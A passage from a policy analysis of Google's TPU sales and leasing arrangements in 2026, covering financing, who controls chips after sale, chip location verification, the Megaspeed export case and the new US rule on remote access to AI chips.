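Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes for leasing its chips. The notes carry 9 per cent interest (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The published accounts do not make clear how this lease relates to the special-purpose vehicle, so it is also unclear how many of the chips Broadcom itself owns.

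Anthropic calls this approach "Anthropic Direct". *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the first such data centre opened in 2026, and that Anthropic named a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations. Anthropic leases buildings before committing to chips. A building it leases today could hold TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or GPUs, so an inspector can't tell from the lease which chips are inside.

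Google also helps finance the buildings. To borrow money for a data centre, a developer has to show the lender a tenant who will pay rent for many years. Fluidstack is too new a tenant to convince lenders on its own, so Google promises to cover the rent if Fluidstack fails to pay. By July 2026, Google had guaranteed up to $44 billion of lease payments on data centres it does not own, compared with $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to Dina (2026), in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*.

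Fluidstack's role may shrink over time. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres, and Hock Tan of Broadcom expects both Anthropic and OpenAI to run their own in the long term. The developers would then have custody of the chips they use to train models.

### Google starts selling TPUs

In April 2026 Google said on an earnings call that it would sell TPUs to customers for use in their own data centres. According to The Information, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke of a "select group of customers", especially in finance and frontier AI.

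Google had first tried a broader approach. In 2025 it talked to neoclouds, including CoreWeave and Crusoe, about hosting TPUs next to their GPUs, but the talks mostly failed. Executives of CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius told The Information in spring 2026 that they had no plans to adopt TPUs soon. Nebius's chief revenue officer said that 99 per cent of the demand he saw was for Nvidia's GPUs, and that the few people who asked about TPUs were often former Google employees. All three companies depend on Nvidia for chips and investment, so they had reasons besides low demand to turn TPUs down.

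The first TPU systems reached customers' data centres in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected only a small part of the revenue from its existing sales agreements in 2026 and the "vast majority" in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Google's own needs limit what it can sell. Pichai said his first priority was to give Google enough chips to compete in developing frontier models.

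In February 2026, Meta reportedly agreed to pay billions of dollars to rent TPUs in Google's cloud. It was also discussing buying millions of the chips for its own data centres but had not reached an agreement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources quoted by The Information. Public details of OpenAI's October 2026 plan to buy TPUs are also limited. Parekh found no financial terms, but did find a job advertisement for an engineer to adapt OpenAI's leading models to TPUs.

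Forecasts for 2027 vary a lot. Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak forecast that Google would sell 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems in the second half of 2026 and 3.2 gigawatts, worth $84 billion, in 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Tan forecast that Broadcom would deliver 5 gigawatts of TPUs to Anthropic alone in 2027. Nowak may not have counted chips that go to Anthropic through Broadcom, or he may have expected delays. Both forecasts imply that gigawatts of TPUs will be outside Google's cloud by the end of 2027.

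### A joint venture and a rival cloud

In May 2026 Blackstone and Alphabet announced a joint venture that would buy TPUs and rent them out. It launched in September as Crux AI, led by former Google executive Benjamin Treynor Sloss, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).

Crux plans to have 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027. Blackstone put in an initial $5 billion, and Crux has also borrowed $22 billion. In November it was asking banks to raise the loan to as much as $29 billion. The loan is secured on the chips and on Crux's contracts with customers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Blackstone-Backed Crux AI Seeks to Raise Its Google TPU Loan* (Faisal, 2026).

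Meta may take most of Crux's first chips. In early December, Bloomberg reported that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts for five years, three quarters of what Crux plans for 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Nears Deal to Lease 375MW of Google TPUs*). The terms could still change, but the reported deal would leave Crux about 125 megawatts for other customers.

Oracle will be the first large cloud company other than Google to offer TPUs. It announced in October 2026 that it would offer them from 2027 but did not disclose capacity or prices, according to EconoTimes' *Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027* (2026). The Information, as cited by Parekh, reports that Oracle is buying the chips and will rent them to large customers it shares with Google.

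Google's head of infrastructure expects more partnerships with outside distributors, according to 东方财富网's *谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片* (2026). A distributor here is a company that rents out TPUs it holds, such as Oracle or Crux. Nvidia's distributors also include firms that resell hardware, but Google has announced no resellers in these deals.

### Who holds the chips and who can switch them off

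Users can now get access to the same TPU in several ways, which give Google very different amounts of control. Answers marked "inferred" are based on how such arrangements normally work, and the companies have not confirmed them.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs them | Who approves the end user | Who could cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented from Google Cloud (Meta's February deal, part of Anthropic's) | Google | Google | Google | Google |
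| Hosted by a partner (Anthropic's leased TPUs) | A special-purpose vehicle for the first gigawatt; Broadcom's own share is not public | Fluidstack or another operator, on Anthropic's behalf | Anthropic (inferred); whether Google or Broadcom has a veto is not public | The operator, physically (inferred); the owner's rights are not public |
| Held in a joint venture (Crux AI) | Crux, with the chips as security for its lenders | Crux (inferred) | Crux (inferred); Alphabet's say is not public | Crux (inferred); the lenders' rights after a default are not public |
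| Sold outright to another cloud (Oracle, from 2027) | Oracle, by press accounts | Oracle | Oracle (inferred); Google's say is not public | Oracle (inferred) |
| Sold outright to a user | The buyer | The buyer or its contractor | The buyer (inferred) | The buyer (inferred); any right Google keeps is not public |

Anthropic is hard to place in this table. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, gave it as an example of a customer that buys TPU systems directly from Google, but Anthropic's own filing describes leases through Broadcom. Both can be true if Google counts a sale to a leasing company as a sale to the chips' user. The lease matters more for governance because the owner has a legal claim on the chips that an ordinary seller would not have.

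Even TPUs rented through Google Cloud may not all stay in buildings that Google runs. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in July 2026 that the company would use more third-party capacity until it had built enough of its own. She did not say which chips this would involve.

### What Google can still control after a sale

When Google housed every TPU, it could stop a customer's job within minutes. Once the chips are in another company's data centre, Google's possible sources of influence are software, spare parts, contracts and financing, and only the financing is well documented.

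Google writes the TPU's compiler and its runtime, the program that runs compiled models on the chip, so it could refuse updates to a buyer that broke an agreement. A frontier developer would be affected within months, because it keeps changing its models and needs faults fixed. But the buyer's existing copy of the software would keep working. To disable the chips remotely, Google would need to have built in some kind of regular check with its servers. Neither Google nor Anthropic mentioned such a check, or a right to withhold updates, when they announced their deals.

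Google's efforts to make TPUs easier to program also weaken this influence, because buyers depend less on its goodwill as it publishes more of the software.

Withholding spare parts would work even more slowly. Google designs its own TPU boards, so a buyer who lost access to replacements could not easily get them elsewhere. But if 5 per cent of the boards failed each year and none were replaced, 86 per cent would still be running after three years. A company with paying customers would dislike that loss, but a smuggler or a foreign state could tolerate it. It is an inference that Google would withhold parts, and Broadcom might be the one supplying them.

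Contracts could do more, because a seller can forbid resale, require the buyer to report where the chips are, or reserve the right to inspect them. Anthropic published many of its agreements with its listing, but large parts are blacked out, including the price per pod, according to Rijo. Whether Google has such terms with any buyer is not public. Such terms should work well against Anthropic or Oracle, which have a lot to lose in an American court, but would do little against a front company that disappears once it has the chips.

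Google's financial influence is easier to see. It comes from the lease guarantees, Alphabet's part in Crux, and Google's ability to tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Broadcom has similar influence, since its notes carry 13 per cent interest instead of 9 if they are issued during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". These terms give the two suppliers a say in whether a project goes ahead and how much it costs. The published terms cover money and deliveries, with no apparent condition on who uses the chips or for what.

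The guarantees may even make Google less willing to act. If Google cut off support for a site and the tenant then stopped paying, Google would owe the rent. Guarantors often secure the right to take over the lease in that situation, which would put Google in charge of the building, but it is not public whether Google has secured that right here. Google also holds a financial interest in Anthropic, its largest outside TPU customer. It would therefore lose money in several ways by disrupting Anthropic, which governments should consider if they hope Google will police its buyers.

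### Do TPUs still stay with known holders?

For now they mostly do. The buyers and lessees named so far (Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Oracle and Crux) are few, American and very visible. An official trying to locate the TPUs outside Google's cloud could start with Broadcom's and Google's delivery records and a few phone calls. Anthropic also has no reason to let chips go. It told investors that its customers want more computing than it can supply, so every missing rack would cost it revenue.

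However, this depends more on market conditions than on any rule. Neoclouds have stayed away from TPUs because their customers want GPUs, not because Google or the US government decided they were unsuitable to hold them. Nebius's chief revenue officer expects that to change once software makes it easier to use several kinds of chip.

TPUs could now go missing from more places. Anthropic's figures of a million chips and well over a gigawatt imply slightly more than a kilowatt per chip. At that rate, Crux's 500 megawatts would power fewer than 500,000 TPUs, or more than 6,000 racks if each chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. The 130 or so Ironwood racks that match a cluster of 20,000 H100s would be about 2 per cent of the total. An honest operator would notice such a loss at once. The danger, as in the Megaspeed case, would be an operator that was involved or had not kept track of its customers'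 hardware.

Crux is not an obvious candidate for chip diversion, because Alphabet and Blackstone back it and banks have lent against the chips. Lenders have an interest in checking that their collateral exists, and might pay for inspections that export officials lack the staff to carry out. A smaller host with private funding would have no supervision from either lenders or export officials.

Chips are also easier to lose before they are installed. Tan said in September 2026 that Broadcom could ship considerably more, but worried whether customers could deploy the chips on time, because buildings and memory were running late. Google is also building up an inventory of TPU systems for sale. Racks in a warehouse run no jobs and bring in no revenue, so their absence could go unnoticed for longer. A regulator that wanted to watch TPUs closely would do well to ask for delivery and installation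 dates and look into long gaps between them.

Sales outside the United States are the largest gap in the public information. Anthropic said the "vast majority" of its April 2026 capacity would be in the United States, so some of it could go abroad. If a tenth of Broadcom's 3.5 gigawatts did, that would be 350 megawatts, nearly as much as Meta may lease from Crux. Pichai named the industries of Google's intended buyers but not their countries. An American company generally needs no licence to ship AI chips to Western Europe if the buyer has no Chinese parent, so a sale there could go ahead without BIS reviewing it first.

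Oracle raises a different problem, because it already operates data centres in many countries and, according to ChinaTalk, runs a large cluster in Malaysia for ByteDance. It has not disclosed where it will put its TPUs. If some go to Southeast Asia, a Chinese company could use them while they remain securely in Oracle's custody. Whether that happens would depend on Oracle's choice of customers and on American law.

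Broadcom's leases run for five years, so the Ironwood chips that Anthropic received in 2026 will be due back around 2031. Their owner will then want to lease them again or sell them. Lenders have evidently considered the resale price, since Broadcom reportedly supports the chips' resale value in the first financing. Under today's thresholds, an Ironwood would still be a controlled chip, because it has nearly eight times the processing performance at which exports to China require a licence. But the seller would be a financing company with an interest in getting the highest price, and these could be the first TPUs to reach a second-hand market in large numbers.

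## 2025 to November 2026: relying on Nvidia's cooperation, and on Google's

A government that wants to find out where AI chips have gone usually has to start with the company that designed them, which for most of the world's AI chips is Nvidia. The fourth claim made for TPUs is that governments depend less on Nvidia's cooperation once Google also supplies chips.

A government needs a chip designer to provide sales records, help with inspections, and a way to check where a chip is after it is sold. It may also want features that help confirm what the chip is doing. BIS can order an American company to hand over its records, and it can make inspections a condition of an export licence. Getting a company to develop a new feature is much harder. A location check depends on the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) and on secret keys that the designer puts into the hardware, so a regulator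 may have nobody else to ask if the designer says the feature is impossible.

### Timing a chip's reply

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, proposes a method for locating a chip. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows that this particular chip answered, and the server measures how long the answer took.

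No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. So:

greatest possible distance in km = 300 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 600 kilometres away. The south coast of Hainan, the nearest large piece of Chinese territory, is about 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, and a reply from there would take almost 13 milliseconds, so the chip can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland.

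The true distance is usually much shorter than the formula allows. Light travels through optical fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If signing takes one millisecond, that adds 150 kilometres to the estimate. A cautious regulator would still use the speed of light in a vacuum, so that a faster cable can't make a chip appear closer than it is.

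A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply could be due to a busy network, so the regulator can repeat the test and keep the shortest time. If a chip never replies, it might be broken, in storage or smuggled into China, and someone has to check in person.

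The secret key is the weak point. If a smuggler extracted it, an ordinary computer next to the landmark could use it to answer in place of a chip already in China. Forwarding the landmark's messages to the smuggled chip wouldn't work, because the reply would arrive too late. The designer therefore has to protect the key inside the chip, which is difficult once the chip is on sale.

This test would have made it harder for the defendants in the Super Micro case to pass off dummy servers as real ones, which they allegedly did by moving serial-number stickers onto them before an inspection. A dummy server can't sign a random number. The test wouldn't detect remote access, because a chip in Johor responds just as quickly when a Chinese company is renting it.

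Google would need to put the key in the TPU itself. A TPU connects to the outside world through a host computer, and if only the host had a key, a thief could take the TPU boards and leave the hosts behind. Pods would make location checks easier, though, because chips exchanging data over Google's short direct links must be close together. An inspector could time the responses of a few chips and infer where the others are.

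### The Chip Security Act and the GAIN AI Act

Congress has been considering whether to make location checks compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the congressional record as copied in wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

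Under an August 2025 text from the U.S. House (2025), the Commerce Department would have a year after the bill became law to require location verification for covered chips before anyone exported them or transferred them abroad. The technology had to be "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment. An earlier draft, the U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), listed several acceptable methods:

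- regular audits or inventories at the approved site;
- regular certificates from a company with its headquarters in the United States, if it can show that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips;
- timed replies to a landmark server;
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary chooses.

In November 2026, the bill still offered a choice between inspections, company attestations and timed signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a Washington Examiner editorial supporting the bill, explains that it would also require chipmakers to report possible diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards.

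Google could certify the TPUs in its own foreign data centres without building new technology, and Microsoft could do the same for the Nvidia GPUs it operates abroad. Timed replies would matter most for chips that leave the control of large American companies, and those chips have mostly been Nvidia's.

The bill's supporters on the committee present it as a measure against theft and smuggling that also carries out part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would need to approve only $12 million in spending up to 2031. Chip companies would have to pay for designing and running the checks.

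In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, said that senators planned to add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence authorisation act, along with two other measures on China's access to AI chips and chipmaking equipment. All three were still only candidates on 10 November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Lawmakers told Reuters that the news about Nvidia's chief executive had made such legislation more likely to pass. The Chip Security Act was still not law in mid-November.

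The GAIN AI Act would have used a different method, requiring chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The Senate included it in its defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December, and it is not among the three measures in the 2026 bill. The January 2026 export rule keeps part of the idea by barring sales to China from delaying American orders.

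Nvidia opposed the GAIN AI Act and said it never deprived American customers in order to serve foreign ones. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy very large numbers of Nvidia's chips, supported the bill. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Google had not taken a position.

### What Nvidia and Google have asked for

Nvidia's public objections to chip safeguards have mostly concerned hidden controls. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued on the company's blog that chips should not contain back doors or kill switches, because hackers and hostile states would exploit them and customers would lose trust in American technology. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, could be tracked or disabled.

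Reber's warning is reasonable about kill switches, but a timed reply can't switch a chip off. It reveals only that the chip is within a certain distance of a server. The remaining objection is commercial, since foreign buyers may not want the US government to know even that.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private that the company could meet them. He recalled their answer as "yeah, of course we can do this", and said they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions, so Foster's account is the only evidence of what its representatives said.

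In December 2025 Nvidia announced a monitoring service that can show data-centre operators where their GPUs are. Nvidia said that customers would choose whether to install the software, and that it only reads data and cannot control the chips. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later asked Nvidia about the possible uses of its monitoring product, Fleet Intelligence. An optional service can help honest operators keep track of their machines, but smugglers wouldn't install it.

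Google has complained more about the obligations of cloud companies. In March 2025 comments to the White House on the planned AI Action Plan, it supported the aim of protecting national security but argued that the Biden administration's export rules, including the AI Diffusion Rule, placed "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud providers. It also asked for simpler licensing and more resources for BIS.

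The Diffusion Rule would have affected Google directly. It required any American cloud company that wanted general permission to build data centres around the world to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside a group of close allies. Nvidia attacked the rule in January 2025 because it would have limited how many chips Nvidia could sell in most countries. Google also wanted the rule dropped, though for different reasons. BIS never enforced the rule and formally scrapped it in November 2026 (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

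### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud with tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs unaccounted for, became the main test of depending on one chip designer.

The best-established facts come from a joint statement by the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026). In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation into possible export violations. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

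Other parts of the story come from unnamed officials. The *New York Times* reported that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the BIS agents in August 2025, during their investigation. He wrote that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials still thought the contact broke procedure and could damage the case. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which summarises the newspaper's report, says the Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work.

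The pause came after the emails, but the reporting does not establish that the emails caused it. Prosecutors can have ordinary reasons to want one department to run a criminal case. The two departments issued a joint statement, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting, and mentioned neither the emails nor a pause in it. The government had announced no charges against Megaspeed by 1 December, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). 黃 (2026) reported in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate.

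Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). He had admitted a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation. This matters for export policy because the head of the company supplying the evidence had a personal connection to the customer under investigation.

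Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. President Trump, who had called for his return the day before, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, but urged Nvidia to continue its internal review of export compliance (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). The board's independent investigation continues. Nvidia has set up a board committee on national security and export controls, and is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

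Also on 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, according to *Recursive Self-Denial*, an analysis by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China. American exporters need a licence to send controlled goods to anyone on this list. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months earlier, but its decision did not bind other companies.

Much of the delay seems to have come from within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over his department's reluctance to list Megaspeed, according to a CNN report carried in ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it" and that acting sooner could have caused a "blow-up with China". Singapore, which was running its own inquiry, asked for American help in September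 2025 and said it received little.

Commerce depended on Nvidia for the records of who had sold Megaspeed its chips, and Nvidia had a financial interest in what those records showed. Google, as a second chip supplier, could not have provided an independent record, because it knew nothing about Megaspeed's GPU purchases. The companies that built and sold the servers were a better second source. Google also could not have made Commerce list Megaspeed any sooner if the government was holding back for fear of offending China.

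### How a rival could help

A second supplier could still help in other cases. Once Google sells TPUs more widely, a company that Nvidia has turned away may ask Google for chips instead, and Google could alert BIS if it knew about the refusal. Google can check the Entity List, but it can't see Nvidia's private "no sell" list. If Google had been selling TPUs to neoclouds in 2025, Megaspeed could have ordered from a supplier that didn't know about the investigation. With two suppliers, a government therefore has to share its suspicions more widely or publish them sooner.

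A rival could also show that a safeguard works. Lawmakers had little evidence against the industry association's claim that location checks might be infeasible, apart from Foster's memory of private conversations. If Google sold TPUs that could respond to location checks from a landmark, nobody could credibly call such checks impossible. The demonstration would also have carried legal weight under the August 2025 text, which allowed Commerce to require only technology that was feasible when the bill became law.

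The draft gave Google little reason to provide the demonstration, though. As long as American companies keep close control of its foreign TPUs, certificates are cheaper than new hardware. Google would need timed replies mainly if it sold TPUs to smaller foreign hosts, and it has not announced any such sales. A government that wanted a working example could pay for one, or make it a condition of buying TPUs for its own use.

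The other hope is that one company's refusal to cooperate would do less harm. When nearly every American AI developer needed Nvidia's chips, it was hard to believe that Washington would punish Nvidia for breaking export rules by stopping some of its sales. That threat is a little easier to believe now that several of the largest developers can also run their models on TPUs.

However, TPUs could not replace Nvidia's chips quickly. The TPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026 had less total computing power than the chips Nvidia supplied in the third quarter of 2025. TSMC could give some of Nvidia's factory capacity to Google, but the chips would take months to arrive and customers would have to adapt their software. Having Google as an alternative therefore helps a government more in a long negotiation than in a sudden dispute.

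### Where Nvidia and Google want the same thing

Google is an awkward check on Nvidia because it is also Nvidia's customer. Google gets about a quarter of its computing power from other companies' chips, mostly Nvidia's, and rents them to cloud customers. It may therefore hesitate to tell Congress that Nvidia is wrong about what is feasible.

A second supplier gives lawmakers a useful second opinion on some rules but not others. Nvidia's largest customers supported the GAIN AI Act because it would have restricted Nvidia and put them at the front of the queue for its chips, so lawmakers heard two sides. Both Nvidia and Google expected to lose business under the Diffusion Rule, so the second supplier added another well-funded opponent.

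The Rhodium Group describes two scenarios for American policy in which this could matter next. In the first, Washington lets Chinese companies keep renting American computing power but steers them to the large American cloud companies. The ratio of computing power installed in the United States to what Chinese companies can use would then fall from seven in 2027 to between three and five by 2030. In the second, Washington enforces its controls strictly and withdraws permission to sell H200s to China, which would raise the 2027 ratio from six to twelve.

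Nvidia has an obvious reason to dislike the second scenario. Huang has argued that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips. Google sells no chips to China, so it would lose less from a ban on sales there. But the first scenario would bring customers to companies like Google, so strict enforcement isn't in its commercial interest either. A supplier and its customer can differ on this, though. Anthropic, the largest outside user of TPUs, supports strict controls.

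Competition could also weaken controls over time. If BIS allows Nvidia to sell to some country, Google can argue that it deserves the same permission, and Nvidia can then point to Google's sales when it asks for more. The January 2026 rule sets its 50 per cent limit on exports to China separately for each product, so a second company that qualified would raise the total allowed. TPUs are unlikely to sell well in China while buyers can get H200s, but competition could have the same effect in other markets where both companies want to sell.

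Having two designs also adds expense. Nvidia and Google use different firmware, boards and networks, so engineers would have to develop each safeguard twice and outside experts would have to test both versions. Smugglers would need to defeat only one version, so if Google protected its keys well and Nvidia did not, they would concentrate on GPUs, and the extra work on TPUs would do little to reduce smuggling overall.

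### Checking training runs on two kinds of chip

All of this becomes harder if governments want to limit how AI companies use their chips. Suppose several countries agreed to require permission for any training run above a certain number of operations. Inspectors would need to check each developer's account of its training runs, ideally without seeing its trade secrets.

Yonadav Shavit described one way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a model from DeepMind. The scheme works roughly as follows:

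1. The firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector reads the snapshots from a random sample of chips and asks the developer which run each one came from. The inspector can then repeat a small part of that run to see whether it produces the same weights.
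4. Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can collect a large number of chips outside the scheme.

The sample can be small. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 5,000 of them for a forbidden run. There is a 95 per cent chance that a randomly chosen chip was not used for the run, so the chance that a random sample of 60 includes none of the 5,000 is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent.

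A second chip design complicates two of these steps. Google would need to write firmware for TPUs that does the same job as Nvidia's, and inspectors would have to trust both versions. Repeating part of a run is also harder on a different kind of chip. Computers round off numbers, and GPUs and TPUs add numbers in different orders, so small differences between their results build up. An inspector who repeated TPU training on GPUs might not know whether a mismatch came from rounding or from cheating. The simplest solution is to repeat TPU runs on TPUs. Until Google began supplying other data centres, inspectors would have had to use Google's own machines. From 2027 they could rent TPUs from Oracle or Crux instead.

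The most serious difficulty is that Google can fill every role in a training run:

| Training run | Chip designer | Data-centre operator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPUs in Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia | Microsoft | OpenAI |
| Anthropic on TPUs it leases | Google | Fluidstack or another operator | Anthropic |
| Anthropic on TPUs in Google's cloud | Google | Google | Anthropic |
| Gemini on Google's TPUs | Google | Google | Google |

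If OpenAI understated a training run in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's bills could reveal it, and firmware written by Nvidia could provide separate evidence. The three companies have business ties, but each would take a legal risk to protect another. For Gemini, the firmware, the record of chip-hours and the account of the training run all come from Google. An agreement could legally require Google to tell the truth, but other governments would want better evidence than an American company's word.

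Inspectors would therefore need evidence from sources other than Google itself. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They think a combination could eventually give states confidence that others were keeping an agreement, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. For Gemini, the separate devices and the whistleblowers would matter most, because they don't require inspectors to trust Google's firmware.

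A monitoring device would have to work with Google's network. The 9,216 chips in an Ironwood pod exchange data over Google's own links, so a device designed for the standard networks in GPU data centres would miss nearly all of that traffic. One pod would perform 10^26 operations in about 160 days if its chips ran at 34 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

Inspectors might be able to use the optical switches in a pod to rule out a large run within it, without learning anything about the model. Jobs on more than 64 chips need the switches to join several racks, so a trustworthy record of the switch settings would show the largest job that the pod could have run as a single machine. Nobody seems to have tried this, and inspectors would also have to watch Google's ordinary data-centre network, which could connect several pods.

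Without such checks, outsiders have to estimate how much compute a model's training used, and they can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models were typically too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier.

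A limit of 10^26 operations would therefore have missed several of the year's most capable models, while a regulator relying on public estimates might have accused Anthropic of breaking it. Kaplan's figures also come from the developer, the party that a verification scheme is supposed to check. Anthropic uses Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs, so each supplier could at most count the hours on its own chips. A regulator would have to add up the records from all three and then work out which hours belonged to the same model.

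## November 2026: the US regulates remote access to chips

Until November 2026, American export controls restricted who could receive an AI chip but hardly affected who could rent one. BIS concluded in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a TPU or an Nvidia GPU could therefore use one in someone else's data centre.

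The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulated remote access to chips through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which has been in force since 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule is 132 pages long and that Commerce used a 2018 law to skip the usual prior consultation.

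### What needs a licence

The rule regulates renting indirectly, through the supply of chips. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer a controlled chip if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, but China is the only one with a large AI industry. BIS will consider each application case by case.

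In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't escape the rule by not asking. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to investigate their customers and anyone who indirectly owns or controls those customers.

The control covers AI chips and the computers that contain them, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately, according to Morrison Foerster. Unlike some US export controls, the rule doesn't exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, so a TPU built into a foreign server is still covered.

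Who has to apply depends on when the Chinese customer arrives:

1. If the supplier knows about the customer before shipping the chips, the supplier needs a licence.
2. If the data centre takes on the customer later, its owner or operator needs one, or whoever else makes the transfer. This applies even to a company that had no part in the original sale.
3. If the data centre was already serving such customers before the rule came out, it has 90 days to obtain a licence, until 17 February 2027. After that it may "face future export restrictions".

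If chips pass to a new operator abroad, the restriction on Chinese customers will still apply. This could matter for Anthropic's leased TPUs, which will return to their owner around 2031.

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption will be awkward to apply. ByteDance, for example, runs TikTok's recommendations but also develops large language models, and the same chips can do both. A data-centre operator would also see little difference between training a recommender and training any other model.

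BIS also commented on the legal status of data centres that had served Chinese companies before the rule. Morrison Foerster calls these comments "significant but contestable". Operators could rely on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, so they would have a reasonable defence if BIS tried to punish them for past rentals.

### How much computing the threshold allows

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the number of chips multiplied by the total processing performance of each. An Ironwood TPU has a TPP of 36,912, so:

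12,000,000 ÷ 36,912 ≈ 325 chips

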